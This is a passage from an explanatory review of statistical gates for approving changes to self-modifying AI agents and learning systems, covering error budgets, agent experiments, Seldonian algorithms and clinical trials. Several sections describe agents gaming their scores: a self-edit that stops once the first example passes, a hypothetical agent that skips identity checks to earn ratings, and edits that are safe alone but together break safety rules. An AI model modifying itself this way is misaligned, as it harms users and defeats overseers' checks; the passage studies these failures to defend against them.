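| 100 | 0.0005% | 202,000 | 128 | 126,000 |

The last column uses Wu and colleagues' sample-size formula with 90% power. The required e-value rises about 5,000-fold between the first test and the hundredth, but the number of tasks only doubles, because each new piece of evidence multiplies the e-value. A developer that can keep enlarging its tests can therefore maintain a lifetime guarantee. One hundred such tests would take about 11 million paired tasks, just under twice as many as if every test used the first test's level.

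Failed candidates also use up the budget, so a developer should formally test only candidates that did well on development data. Combining ten small changes into one candidate also saves nine tests, but a harmful change can go unnoticed among nine useful ones.

Statisticians have found ways to waste less of the error budget. Tian and Ramdas (2019), in *Online control of the familywise error rate*, describe a method that adds the level of each successful test to the level of the next. With the schedule above, if the first candidate passes at 2.5%, the second is tested at 0.83% + 2.5% = 3.33%. The guarantee still holds because a correct adoption uses up none of the permitted error, and errors after a false adoption don't affect a guarantee that limits only the chance of making any error at all. *The Online Closure Principle* (2022) includes the extreme version, in which every candidate is tested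 at the full 5% until one fails, after which no candidate can pass. In Tian and Ramdas's simulations, passing levels on made almost no difference unless the good candidates came at the beginning.

Their adaptive methods gain much more by deducting from the error budget mainly for candidates that look worthless. For example, a gate might deduct nothing if the p-value is below one half and twice the test's level if it is above. A worthless candidate has a p-value above one half at least half of the time, so its average deduction is still at least the test's level, while a good candidate usually causes no deduction. Tian and Ramdas prove that this works if the test results are independent or depend only on nearby results. It saves little if most candidates are worthless, as they were in the BranchCert experiments.

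### Alpha-death

Developers often cannot enlarge their tests. A hospital, for example, sees only a limited number of patients each month. When the amount of data per test is fixed, good candidates become less likely to pass as the significance level shrinks. Ramdas and colleagues use the term "alpha-death" for the point at which the remaining error budget is so small that almost no candidate passes.

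Wu and colleagues calculated how quickly this happens to the candidate in their betting simulation, which wins 55% of at most 512 comparisons. Their betting test adopts it 23.6% of the time if it comes first in the series, 4.6% if it comes tenth and 1.0% if it comes fortieth. A better test would help, but not enough, since even the best possible test of that size would adopt the candidate 62.0%, 14.6% and 4.0% of the time in those positions.

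A different schedule cannot prevent this either. If the levels must total no more than 5%, at most five tests can have a level of 1% or more, and at most 50 can have a level of 0.1% or more. The developer can choose only which tests get the higher levels.

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Wu and colleagues prove that under certain conditions only finitely many candidates will ever pass, even if the proposer keeps finding real improvements. The proof has three conditions:

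- The levels add up to at most δ, whatever happens.
- In every round, the test would adopt a worthless candidate with a probability of at most αₖ.
- The evidence from one test is limited. No result is more than C times as likely with the actual candidate as with a worthless one, and C is the same for all tests.

The actual candidate then passes with probability at most C·αₖ, because each result that leads to adoption is at most C times as likely as it would be for a worthless candidate. Summing these bounds over all tests shows that the expected number of adoptions is at most C·δ, which is finite.

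Suppose each test consists of ten comparisons that the candidate either wins or loses. A perfect candidate wins all ten, and one that is only as good as the incumbent wins all ten once in 1,024 attempts, so C is 1,024 and the expected number of adoptions is at most 51. With the schedule δ/[k(k + 1)], adoptions stop much sooner. The level of the seventh test is 0.05/56, which is below 1/1,024, so from then on even a candidate that wins all ten comparisons is not adopted.

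With 512 comparisons per test, the limit is a number with more than 150 digits, which is no help in predicting when a real system would stop improving. The fall from 23.6% to 1.0% over 40 tests is a much better guide. The theorem also does not apply if the tests can grow without limit. In practice, the theorem means that a developer cannot have a lifetime guarantee, a fixed test size and endless improvement all at once.

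### Forgetting old errors

Feng and colleagues give up the lifetime guarantee so that the test size doesn't have to keep shrinking. Their BAC policy limits the expected number of bad approvals only within a moving window, so a test's alpha becomes available again once the test has left the window. With a limit of 0.2 and a window of 15 time points, the gate can use an alpha of about 1.3% at each time point for as long as it runs, which requires an e-value of about 75. Under Wu and colleagues' schedule, the seventh test already requires an e-value of more than 1,000.

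However, errors may accumulate from one window to the next. Over 200 time points, the limit permits between two and three bad approvals. A window of one time point would control almost nothing in the long run, and an infinite window would bring back alpha-death, so someone has to choose and justify a length in between. Error spending from before the window no longer counts, but a candidate still has to be acceptable compared with all earlier versions, including those adopted before the window began.

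### Earning alpha back

In 2008, Dean Foster and Robert Stine proposed alpha-investing, which lets a gate earn new alpha by making discoveries. The gate starts with some alpha-wealth, stakes part of it on each test and receives a reward whenever a candidate passes. In the version that Ramdas and colleagues describe, a gate with a wealth of 0.05 might stake 0.01 on a test, which is then run at a level of 0.01/1.01, or 0.99%. If the candidate fails, the wealth falls to 0.04, and five failures in a row at the same stake would leave nothing. If the first candidate passes, the gate gets its 0.01 back plus a reward of 0.05, so its wealth rises to 0.10.

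A gate that keeps finding improvements can therefore keep testing at useful levels. It limits the expected number of false adoptions to at most 5% of one plus the expected number of adoptions, so it permits more errors as the expected number of adoptions grows. However, it no longer limits the probability of ever making an error to 5%.

A developer could exploit this by alternating between two versions that are each within the margin of the other, collecting a reward every time. BABR, Feng and colleagues' version of alpha-investing, therefore gives a reward only for a new "benchmark", an adopted version shown to be *better* than the last benchmark, with no margin allowed. Each benchmark in the window raises the permitted expected number of bad approvals by 0.2. In a simulation where every proposal was four points better than the current version, average sensitivity over the run was slightly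 higher under BABR (75.7%) than under BAC (75.3%), but lower than under Reset (77.1%). When the models improved slowly, BABR rarely found a new benchmark and behaved like BAC.

Ramdas and colleagues warn of "piggybacking", in which a gate makes a series of bad decisions using alpha that it earned long ago. After 95 good adoptions, for example, five bad ones in a row would bring the share of bad adoptions to only 5%. They propose giving old decisions less weight. With a discount of 1% per test, an adoption from 100 tests ago counts only 37% as much as a new one. The gate can also pause adoptions when its wealth runs out and resume once its earlier decisions carry little weight.

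### Limiting the share of bad adoptions

The familywise error rate is the probability of making at least one false discovery. The false discovery rate is the expected share of discoveries that are false, counted as zero if there are no discoveries. If no candidate is any good, the two rates are equal, because any change the gate adopts is then a false discovery, which makes the share 100%. If many candidates are good, the false discovery rate is much easier to control, so the gate can test at higher significance levels.

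TRUST, the gate that Gao and colleagues built for agents that edit their own harness, limits this share. Suppose the limit is 30% over 30 rounds. The basic version allots one percentage point of that limit to each round and sets the level of each test by multiplying that one point by one plus the number of adoptions so far. The level is 1% before the first adoption, 5% after four and 10% after nine, unless a preset ceiling is lower.

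A false adoption that follows four others adds at most one fifth to the final share of false adoptions, because there will be at least five adoptions in total. Its probability is at most 5%, so it adds at most 1% to the expected share, which equals the charge for that change. The 30 charges add up to 30%, so the expected share is at most 30%.

A rule that limits the share of bad adoptions can allow three in ten. Statisticians developed these methods for research in which a false discovery about one gene does not make the other discoveries false. In a series of software versions, however, each adoption becomes the basis for the next, and one bad version can harm every user until somebody replaces it. Such a rule also counts all bad versions equally, whether they are slightly too weak or delete patients' records.

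Gao and colleagues also count an update as bad only if it is worse than the incumbent by at least a chosen margin, which was ten points in their main experiments. A series of updates that each lost nine points would therefore contain no bad adoptions. Their agents lost almost nothing in practice, but the guarantee does not rule out bio-creep. Ruling it out would require an additional comparison with earlier versions.

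A lifetime limit can also be stricter than the situation requires. Wu and colleagues simulated 40 rounds of changes 2,000 times in each of four settings, and compared their lifetime budget with a gate that tested every candidate at 5%. The budget reduced the share of runs with any false adoption from 3–4% to 0.2% or less. But at least 98.7% of that reduction came from runs in which the only false adoptions were changes with no effect. In one setting with small improvements, the budget also cut the average number of good changes adopted per run from 1.3 to 0.3.

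The choice should therefore depend on how much harm one false adoption can do. If a bad version only wastes computing time and the developer can restore the old one, a limit on the share of false adoptions is enough. If a single bad version can injure patients, a limit on the probability of any false adoption is worth its drawbacks. A developer can also use both, with a lifetime budget for a few safety measures and a limit on the share for accuracy.

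### Periodic review

Feng and colleagues conclude that no fully automatic policy in their study can control errors indefinitely and still adopt good changes quickly. They suggest that human experts do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years, and that the manufacturer use an automatic gate in between. They note that the FDA treats clinical trials similarly, since every new trial starts with a fresh alpha.

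If a manufacturer starts a new budget of 5% every two years, the total probability of a false adoption over ten years can approach 25%, so restarting the budget does not by itself preserve the lifetime guarantee. The manufacturer must also use each review to find and reverse bad versions that passed the gate. By then it may have two years of new cases, enough to compare the current version with its predecessors much more precisely than any single test allowed. If each review found and reversed four out of five bad adoptions, the probability that one went unreversed over the ten years would return to at most 5%, although patients might have depended on a bad version for up to two years before the review.

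## What experiments with self-modifying agents found

Proofs can limit how often a gate adopts a bad change, but they don't show whether an agent is better off with a gate. A gate also rejects some good changes, and it uses computing time that could have gone into finding more. Since 2025, several researchers have let systems modify themselves under different gates and compared the results.

### How much damage false adoptions do

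Wu and colleagues first used a problem small enough that they could calculate every answer in advance. A program estimated the area under a curve by cutting it into 8 to 64 slices, and only the number of slices could change. Its score was the share of 36 curves for which the estimate was close enough to the true area. Each run started at 16 slices and lasted 40 rounds, and in each round the proposer picked a nearby number of slices at random. A simple gate adopted any candidate that beat the current setting on eight randomly drawn curves. A statistical gate used those eight comparisons as a first screen, then ran a betting test with up to 1,024 more, under a lifetime error budget of 5%.

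When estimates had to be within 0.001 of the true area, the simple gate made at least one false adoption in 76.5% of 2,000 runs, and the statistical gate made none. The statistical gate needed about 2,850 comparisons per run instead of 320, but raised the average final score only from 75.8% to 77.7%. Every run in which the simple gate made a false adoption included a change that actually lowered the score, but the proposer kept suggesting nearby settings, so a later round could often repair the damage. A gate that tested each candidate at 5%, with no lifetime budget, also made no false adoptions and needed slightly fewer comparisons than the statistical gate.

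With a stricter limit of 0.0001, even the simple gate made no false adoptions, and all three gates ended at 61.0%. A worse setting apparently never solved a curve that a better one missed, so a bad candidate could not look better by luck. The statistical gate tripled the resources used without any benefit at this limit.

Agents built on language models are noisier, because they may answer the same question differently each time. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) on school mathematics problems. In each round, a second model proposed one edit to the agent's system prompt. A simple gate adopted every edit that raised the score on a reused set of 40 problems. The paper's statistical gate, also called PACE, uses the betting game described earlier with a stake of one half, and adopts an edit once the gambler's dollar has grown to $20. That takes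 at least eight wins, and more if the candidate has any losses. The guarantee limits the probability of a false adoption to 5% for each candidate, not for the whole run.

In one experiment, no large improvement was available. The simple gate adopted between 13 and 21 edits per run, depending on the model, and 72% to 100% of those edits brought no improvement on fresh problems. PACE adopted only two edits in nine runs, and neither was an improvement. Under the simple gate, the smallest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy. The middle one lost 3.1, but its three runs varied so much that the loss may be due to chance. The largest model lost no accuracy, but none of its edits helped.

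In another experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, so the one real improvement available in each run was to remove it. PACE adopted that edit and no other in every run. With PACE, the largest model gained 74 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4 between runs. With the simple gate, it gained 54 points with a standard deviation of 30, because in some runs the gate also adopted a seriously harmful edit. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems did as well as PACE, so most of the benefit came from using a statistical test at all. Because PACE could stop early, it used about 18% fewer evaluations than the simple gate.

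PACE was less successful when the planted instruction did less damage. Removing the instruction was then worth about 18 points. PACE gained 14 of these and the simple gate gained all 18, although 17% of the changes the simple gate adopted were harmful. ZayxShawn found much the same pattern on a second set of mathematics problems and on science questions, but all the tests used prompt edits and one family of models, with three to five runs per setting.

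### What strict gates cost

In the four synthetic settings from the previous section, Wu and colleagues also measured how much the system had improved after 40 rounds. In all four, it improved less with the lifetime budget than with a gate that tested every candidate at 5%. It ended about 4% lower where large improvements were available and about 75% lower where only small ones were. The budgeted gate also used 3% to 29% more comparisons, and almost all the false adoptions it prevented were harmless.

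Gao and colleagues compared five gates on agents that edit their own harness. They tested agents using two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, on three benchmarks: questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA), questions that require reasoning about numbers in a text (DROP), and programming problems (APPS). The proposer could edit the agent's reasoning rules, choice of documents, memory and workflow. The researchers tested each gate on all six combinations of model and benchmark, with five runs of 30 rounds for each combination. Each round compared the most promising of three proposals with the incumbent on up to 40 of 200 validation tasks. The researchers measured the true effect on a separate set of 300 tasks that no gate had access to.

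Two of the gates limited the probability of any false adoption over the whole run, as Wu and colleagues propose. One used Hoeffding's formula to allow for luck, and the other used Bernstein's. The table shows averages over the six combinations.

| Gate | Final gain in score | Adoptions that were no improvement | Improving candidates adopted | Largest drop during a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 23.6 points | 45.6% | 51% | 5.0 points |
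| PACE | 22.4 points | 1.1% | 8% | 0.01 points |
| Lifetime limit (Hoeffding) | 2.8 points | 0% | 0.6% | 0 points |
| Lifetime limit (Bernstein) | 0 points | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.8% | 14% | 0.05 points |

TRUST gained slightly more than the simple gate while adopting far fewer of the good candidates. A few large repairs probably accounted for most of the progress, because the researchers had deliberately put faults in the starting harness. On HotpotQA, for example, the agent was initially instructed to answer every question with the title of the first document and ignore the rest. The simple gate found such repairs quickly and then lost some of the gain through bad changes, but it still finished ahead of TRUST in two of the six combinations.

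One of its bad changes came in round 17 of a programming run. The proposer suggested that the agent finish once its program seemed to pass the first example in the problem statement. On 40 validation problems, four scores rose and two fell, and the average went from 60.5% to 64.5%, so the simple gate adopted the change. On the 300 separate problems, the average fell from 75.1% to 67.0%. In one of these problems, the program had to find the smallest and largest possible number of days off in a Martian year of n days, with weeks like ours. The changed agent's program ignored any days left over after the last full week when it calculated the maximum. It was right for the first example, a year of exactly two weeks, but failed four of the five test cases.

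In the basic version of TRUST described earlier, each of the 30 rounds gets one percentage point of the 30% limit on bad adoptions. The full rule divides what remains by the number of rounds left, and a language model can raise or lower the round's share after reading the proposed change and the results of earlier rounds. Suppose that after ten rounds, 20 points remain for 20 rounds and the gate has adopted three candidates. The default share is one point, and the gate multiplies it by one plus the number of adoptions, so it tests the next candidate at the 4% level. If the language model doubles the share, the level becomes 8% and 18 points remain for the other 19 rounds. Bad advice can waste part of the limit but cannot make the gate exceed it, because a round can use only what is left and the gate sets the level before the test. The advice may not matter much. In the one combination where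 the researchers switched it off, the final score was 43.8% instead of 44.9%, and each figure had a standard error of more than one point.

The tolerance, or non-inferiority margin, mattered far more. In the same combination, HotpotQA with DeepSeek, the results were as follows:

| Tolerance | Final gain | Adoptions that were no improvement | Largest drop during a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | none adopted | 0 points |
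| 0.05 | 4.9 points | 0% | 0 points |
| 0.10 | 11.6 points | 10% | 0.02 points |
| 0.15 | 11.6 points | 58% | 5.3 points |

The test's formula helps explain the jump between 0.10 and 0.15. Ignoring a small correction for reused data, a candidate that ties with the incumbent on all 40 tasks gets an e-value of about 9 if the tolerance is 0.10 and about 45 if it is 0.15. After four adoptions, the default level is 5% and the gate requires an e-value of only 20, so a candidate that changes nothing can pass with a tolerance of 0.15. The guarantee still holds, because it covers only losses of at least 15 points.

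TRUST's low rate of useless adoptions is therefore an experimental result that its guarantee does not cover. The reported averages and standard errors imply that only two of TRUST's 30 runs adopted any change that was not an improvement. Such changes made up half of the adoptions in one run and a third in the other. PACE had one run with a useless adoption. With so few of these runs, the experiment cannot show which gate makes fewer errors.

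It also doesn't show that lifetime limits are hopeless, although one of the two gates that used them adopted only three changes in 30 runs and the other adopted none. Gao and colleagues gave both a generous total error budget of 50%, so the first test had a level of 12.5%, less strict than PACE's 5%. But Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, and with 40 tasks it requires a lead of 32 points even at that level, rising to 47 by the tenth test. At PACE's level, it would require 39. Much of the problem was therefore that the test was weak and had few tasks to work with. Combining a lifetime limit with a betting test would have made the comparison fairer.

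### When testing costs more than improving

Sengupta tested the four-layer agent SEA on 52 real software problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. With GPT-5.5 as the base model, SEA solved 34 problems with its improvement methods on and 29 with them off and the surrounding software unchanged. With GLM 5.2, it solved 28 with them on and 24 with them off. Each number comes from a single run.

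Another of Sengupta's runs suggests how much these scores can vary. It used only the statistical gate for harness edits, which adopted none, so the agent kept its original harness throughout. It solved 36 problems, seven more than the run with every method off. Sengupta attributes the difference to luck, though SEA also keeps good solutions produced by rejected harnesses, which may have helped. Either way, scores can differ by more than the reported gains of four and five even when no edit is adopted.

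This gate was too slow for the runs with the full set of methods. It has to run both versions of the agent on whole software problems, so a round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with about seven for all the other methods together.

A gate that used fewer resources did run, on repairs to SEA's editing tools. About half of the agent's proposed code edits could not be applied, apparently because the model had copied the plus and minus signs that mark changed lines. The obvious repair, which a developer might well have installed without checking, was to remove the signs. The gate tested this repair on 34 recorded failures, and it fixed none of them. Most of the failed edits targeted code that an earlier patch had already replaced.

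By contrast, the image classifiers that Wu and colleagues tested, described earlier, took much longer to train than to test. Training the first incumbent and its six possible successors took about four hours on one graphics card, while each test on 25,000 images took half a minute. The only version adopted raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4% on images not used in training or at the gate. A copy trained for the same extra time at the old learning rate reached 68.8%, so most of the gain came from the new learning rate rather than longer training.

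That run had only two tests, but the evidence for its one adoption was much better than in the team's earlier experiments. In their revised paper, Wu and colleagues no longer count several previously reported adoptions as statistically supported. One of these had a large average gain but apparently rested on only 10 or 12 repeated training runs. When the team recalculated its confidence limit under plausible assumptions, the data were still compatible with a loss.

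A classifier can process thousands of test images in seconds, but an agent has to do a whole job for each test task, so testing costs more as the jobs get longer. Developers will then be tempted to omit the gate, as Sengupta did, or to use so few tasks that it rejects nearly every change.

### Edits that are safe alone and unsafe together

All these gates accepted or rejected changes based on how well the system did its tasks. Suppose a customer-service agent learns that customers give it better ratings when it skips the identity check. A gate based on ratings would accept this change, and more data would only strengthen the evidence that skipping the check raises ratings.

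Researchers call this kind of harmful self-modification "misevolution". Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, cite work by Shao and colleagues, among others, that found vulnerabilities in the memories, skills and tools that agents change for themselves. They themselves ask whether edits that are safe separately can be unsafe together.

In one example, a rule lets every member of an authorised group use the bank accounts in the agent's memory. One edit adds Bob to the group, and another adds a bank account to the memory. Bob can use the account only after both edits, because the first gives him permission and the second makes the account available.

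To find out how often this happens, the researchers built an agent on the model Qwen3-32B and let existing methods modify its memory, prompts, skills and tools. No attacker was involved. They took pairs of edits to different components and ran each task with the original harness, with each edit alone and with both edits. They counted a failure only if the agent was safe with the original harness, was safe and still useful with each edit alone, and broke a safety rule with both. They also checked the record of the agent's actions for evidence that the combination had caused the violation. For triples, all the smaller combinations also had to be safe.

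| Benchmark | Pairs unsafe only together | Triples unsafe only together |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

The benchmarks selected tasks and edits differently, which is why the rates differ so much and why none of them is an estimate for agents in general. But the 43 pairs and 18 triples are enough to show that approving each edit separately does not ensure that the resulting system is safe.

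Adopting one change at a time gives some protection, because the gate tests the second edit with the first already in place. The gate can still miss the problem if no test task uses both edits, or if the score doesn't reflect the violation. In the bank example, the agent may even score higher because it can now complete Bob's request. A developer who tests two edits separately against the same incumbent and then installs both loses this protection.

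Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With ten items in each of three components, there are 300 pairs and 1,000 triples of items from different components, and one new item adds another 120. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a monitor that keeps a map of items that might interact and checks a combination only when the agent is about to act on it. The monitor had to check only 20% to 34% of the agent's proposed actions, and at most 1.27% of cases on any benchmark still ended in such a failure. Like a runtime shield, the monitor can stop a dangerous combination that the gate has already let through.

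### From 40 rounds to years of use

Wu and colleagues ran their simulations for forty rounds, which would take more than three years at a hospital that retrains its model every month, but less than two days for an agent that proposes a change every hour.

The mix of candidates is also likely to change during a long deployment. Gao and colleagues' agents began with planted faults, so large improvements were available from the start. Once an agent has made the easy repairs, most further proposals will probably be useless or slightly harmful, as in ZayxShawn's experiment with no large improvement available. Settings that worked for 30 rounds may therefore be too loose or too strict for a longer series. PACE's guarantee would allow an average of up to 50 false adoptions in 1,000 useless candidates. If TRUST had to spread its 30% limit evenly over 1,000 rounds instead of 30, its first adoption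 would require an e-value of about 3,300 instead of 100.

The simple gate's failure is easier to extrapolate, because it adopted useless changes in most of the agent experiments that included it, and more rounds would give it more opportunities to do so. But ZayxShawn also reports a case in which it adopted almost nothing, because the agent's original prompt was already close to the best possible. How much harm the useless changes would do over several years is less certain. The average damage in these experiments was modest, partly because a later version could recover lost accuracy. None of the experiments that compared gates included irreversible losses, such as a payment to the wrong person or a leaked medical record.

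Rare errors are also hard to measure with so few runs. Two of TRUST's 30 runs contained a useless adoption, so the 95% confidence interval for the true share of such runs is about 1% to 22%. A better experiment would start with an agent that already works well, continue for hundreds of rounds, test safety as well as task scores, and be repeated many times. SEA's gate for harness edits took 90 minutes per round, and at that rate a single run of 1,000 rounds would take two months.

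## Approving the learning rule instead of each update

A system that learns from its users all day could produce new versions faster than a gate such as SEA's could test them. A developer can instead fix the procedure that produces the versions, called the learning rule, have it approved once, and let it run. The rule specifies which data the system learns from, which of its parts may change, how often and by how much.

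### Evidence about a version and evidence about a procedure

Testing one trained version shows little about the procedure that produced it, no matter how many test examples are used. To compare two procedures, Wu and colleagues do a new training run with each and count the difference between the two runs' scores as a single observation.

Suppose the current version is right 78% of the time, and a procedure produces versions that are right 80% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of three percentage points between runs. The procedure improves the system on average, but about a quarter of its versions are worse than the current one. Conversely, a version that is right 84% of the time should pass its test, but the next run of the same procedure may produce one that is right only 77% of the time.

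To show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of the versions a procedure produces are bad, a developer needs 59 runs in a row without a bad one. If each run takes a week, that is more than a year of training. Wu and colleagues also assume that all these runs use the same data, whereas a deployed system will learn from data that do not exist yet. Approving its learning rule therefore requires either a guarantee that covers future data or strict limits on what the system can do.

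### Algorithms that can return "no solution found"

One kind of learning rule checks its own results before returning them. In 2015, Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh published one such method, called high-confidence policy improvement. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as which treatment to give which patient. The method uses records collected under the old policy to estimate how well a new one would have done. If the new policy would choose a recorded action twice as often as the old one did, that record gets a weight of two. The method returns the new policy only if a lower confidence limit on its performance exceeds a level set by the user. The estimates become unreliable over long sequences of decisions because the weights multiply. For example, a record of ten decisions that are each twice as likely under the new policy gets a weight of 1,024.

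Thomas and other colleagues extended the idea to machine learning in general, and published it in *Science* in 2019. They called such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a mathematician in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user defines unacceptable behaviour with a function g that is positive if a solution misbehaves. An algorithm a that receives data D must then satisfy

P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability refers to all the data sets the algorithm might receive, so the guarantee applies to the procedure. If many users ran the algorithm on different data from the same source, the expected share of runs that return an unacceptable solution would be at most δ.

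An algorithm that always had to return a solution could not keep this promise, because there may be too little data or the constraint may be impossible to meet. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) therefore allows an algorithm to answer "No Solution Found", after which the user can keep the existing mechanism, but the algorithm must give this answer rarely to be useful.

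Seldonian algorithms commonly use one part of their data to select a candidate and another to test its safety. Suppose a hospital wants a model that flags severe infections and misses at most 10% of them. The allowed chance of accepting a model that breaks this limit, δ, is 5%. The hospital has records of 1,000 severe infections that it has not used for training, and the algorithm reserves 600 of them for the safety test. A model that misses slightly more than 10% of all cases has about a 4% chance of missing 47 or fewer of the 600, and about a 6% chance of missing 48 or fewer. A candidate therefore passes if it misses at most 47.

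The algorithm compares three versions on the other 400 cases:

| Version | Missed cases | False alarms | Chance of passing the safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 (9.5%) | 6% | 9% |
| B | 26 (6.5%) | 9% | 92% |
| C | 14 (3.5%) | 14% | almost 100% |

The last column assumes that each version's true miss rate is the one in the table. Version A has the fewest false alarms and a miss rate below 10%, but it would probably fail the safety test. The algorithm selects B, which has the fewest false alarms of the versions that are likely to pass. It returns B if B misses 41 of the 600 cases, but returns "no solution found" if B misses 52, even though that is only 8.7%. The algorithm may not then try C on the same 600 cases at the same confidence level, because that would count as a second test.

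The chance of passing also depends on how the data is divided. With only 200 cases in the safety test, a candidate could miss at most 12 and still pass, and B would pass slightly less than half the time.

"No solution found" also does not mean the existing mechanism is safe, since the algorithm has not tested it. δ applies to a single run, so a hospital that runs the algorithm every week needs an error budget for the whole series.

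### Recalibrating a risk model after every patient

A learning rule's updates don't each need to be tested if there is a mathematical limit on the harm they can do. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues proved such a limit for models that predict a patient's risk (*Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, 2021).

In the simplest version, the original model stays locked, and the method adjusts only a short formula that turns the model's score s into a probability:

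p = 1/(1 + e^(−a − b·s))

Changing *a* raises or lowers all the probabilities, and changing *b* makes them more or less sensitive to the score. If the disease becomes rarer, for example, *a* should fall. The method starts with a probability distribution over possible values of *a* and *b*. After each patient's outcome, it updates this distribution by Bayes' theorem, then averages over it to make the next prediction. The formula can also include facts about the patient, such as age, or the score of a second model that developers keep retraining.

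The guarantee is that the updated model's average loss over the whole period will not exceed the locked model's by more than a margin the developer chooses in advance. The loss for one patient is −ln of the probability that the model gave to what happened. If a patient falls ill, a predicted risk of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 20% gives 1.61.

A simplified case shows why this is possible. Suppose the method initially gives the locked model a weight of one half and divides the other half among alternatives. The probability it assigns to the whole sequence of outcomes is the weighted average of the models' probabilities. This is at least half of the locked model's probability, so the method's total loss is at most ln 2, or 0.69, higher than the locked model's. Over 500 patients, that is at most 0.0014 per patient, whatever their outcomes.

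In the real method, a and b can take infinitely many values, so no single pair has a weight of one half. The permitted total then grows with the number of patients, but slowly enough that the average still shrinks towards zero. With d adjustable numbers and T patients, the average is on the order of (d/T)·ln(1 + T/d). A narrower starting distribution around the locked model reduces the possible harm but makes the method adapt more slowly.

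The researchers replayed 108,002 hospital admissions in San Francisco from 2012 to 2020, using a model that predicted a diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Diagnoses became rarer over those years, and the locked model's probabilities became inaccurate. Adjusting a and b reduced an index of calibration error, which is ideally zero, from 1.53 to 0.69. It barely changed the AUC (0.904 to 0.906), because recalibration changes the probabilities much more than the ranking of patients. Adding a regularly retrained model to the formula raised the AUC to 0.924 and reduced the calibration error to 0.43. The retrained model on its own had the same AUC, but its calibration error was 0.66 and it had no guarantee.

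The proof needs no assumption about how patients or their outcomes change, but the guarantee has other conditions and limits:

- The hospital must learn each patient's true outcome, which is difficult if doctors act on the predictions.
- The formula must be able to return to the original model, so it has to include that model's score.
- The limit on the average loss grows in proportion to the number of adjustable values. It would be useless for updating all the weights of a large neural network.
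- The guarantee covers the average over time, so the updated model can be worse than the locked one for a while. In one simulation, the second model suddenly deteriorated, and the combined predictions became worse before they recovered.
- It also covers the average over patients. To protect a particular group, the hospital has to run a separate copy of the method for that group.

A guarantee that the system will do no worse than the locked model is of little use if the locked model has become useless. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) limits the absolute loss by letting the system abstain from making a prediction and counting each abstention as a fixed loss. The system learns from experience how readily to approve updates, and abstains more often if performance keeps dropping. If the loss for abstaining is 0.20 and the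 margin is 0.05, the expected average loss stays below 0.25. This guarantee holds only if the patient population changes by a limited amount from one period to the next and doctors can manage without a prediction.

### Health trials that fixed the learning rule in advance

In some health trials, such as HeartSteps and Oralytics, the learning rule is part of the treatment, and the algorithm changes what each participant receives. In an adaptive trial, researchers instead change how they compare treatments.

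*Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the learning rule for the second trial of HeartSteps, a smartphone app that encourages people to walk. Five times a day, an algorithm decides at random whether to send an activity suggestion. The probability of sending one depends on how likely the suggestion is to produce enough extra steps in the next half hour to outweigh the risk that the person will tire of suggestions. The algorithm updates its estimates every night.

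The team used an earlier trial with 37 adults to choose the algorithm's inputs and starting estimates. The team also set limits that no update could change. The probability of sending a suggestion stayed between 10% and 80%, and the app sent nothing if the person seemed to be driving. The probability limits kept the algorithm experimenting and allowed researchers to later compare results with and without suggestions.

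A pilot with eight people revealed two faults in the rule. One person did not respond to the suggestions, but the algorithm kept sending them with a probability of 20% to 40% even after its estimate of their effect fell below zero. Another responded well at first and began to lose interest around 10 July, but the algorithm did not start sending fewer suggestions until 16 July. Both faults came from the rule working as written, so checking that the software followed the rule would not have found them. The team began revising the rule during the pilot phase.

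Evidence for a rule from one group of people may not apply to the next. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares the later HeartSteps trials. Heart patients in Seattle walked most around midday, while overweight adults in Southern California walked most in the morning and late afternoon. Xu and colleagues built a simulator of future participants so that teams can compare learning rules before each trial and commit to one. It reproduced walking patterns better than simpler simulators, but they have not yet tested whether it leads to better rules.

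Oralytics encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report on 79 participants in Los Angeles, each enrolled for 70 days between September 2023 and July 2024. Twice a day, the algorithm decided whether to send a prompt to each participant's phone. Every Sunday, it used all participants' data to update one shared set of estimates. American rules for publicly funded trials required the team to register the treatment, including the algorithm, beforehand, so the team could not improvise changes to the algorithm during the trial.

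The team had little evidence for designing the rule. According to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022), an earlier study had recorded how 32 people brushed their teeth over 28 days but had sent them no messages, so the data could not show how people respond to messages. A pilot with ten participants followed in spring 2023.

The researchers prepared three fallbacks. Every morning, the system made a schedule of prompts for the next 70 days, so a phone that received no new schedule could use its last one. If the system could not make a schedule, it chose each prompt with 50% probability. If a record had missing or damaged data, the system stored it but did not learn from it. This third fallback was especially important because a bad record could have affected every participant's prompts.

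*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team sorted problems by severity. Red problems, such as sending far too many prompts or failing to save data, could harm participants or ruin the study. Yellow problems prevented the algorithm from learning or personalising properly, and green ones only needed to be documented for the later analysis. The software sent automatic emails about many faults, and staff checked a dashboard every day.

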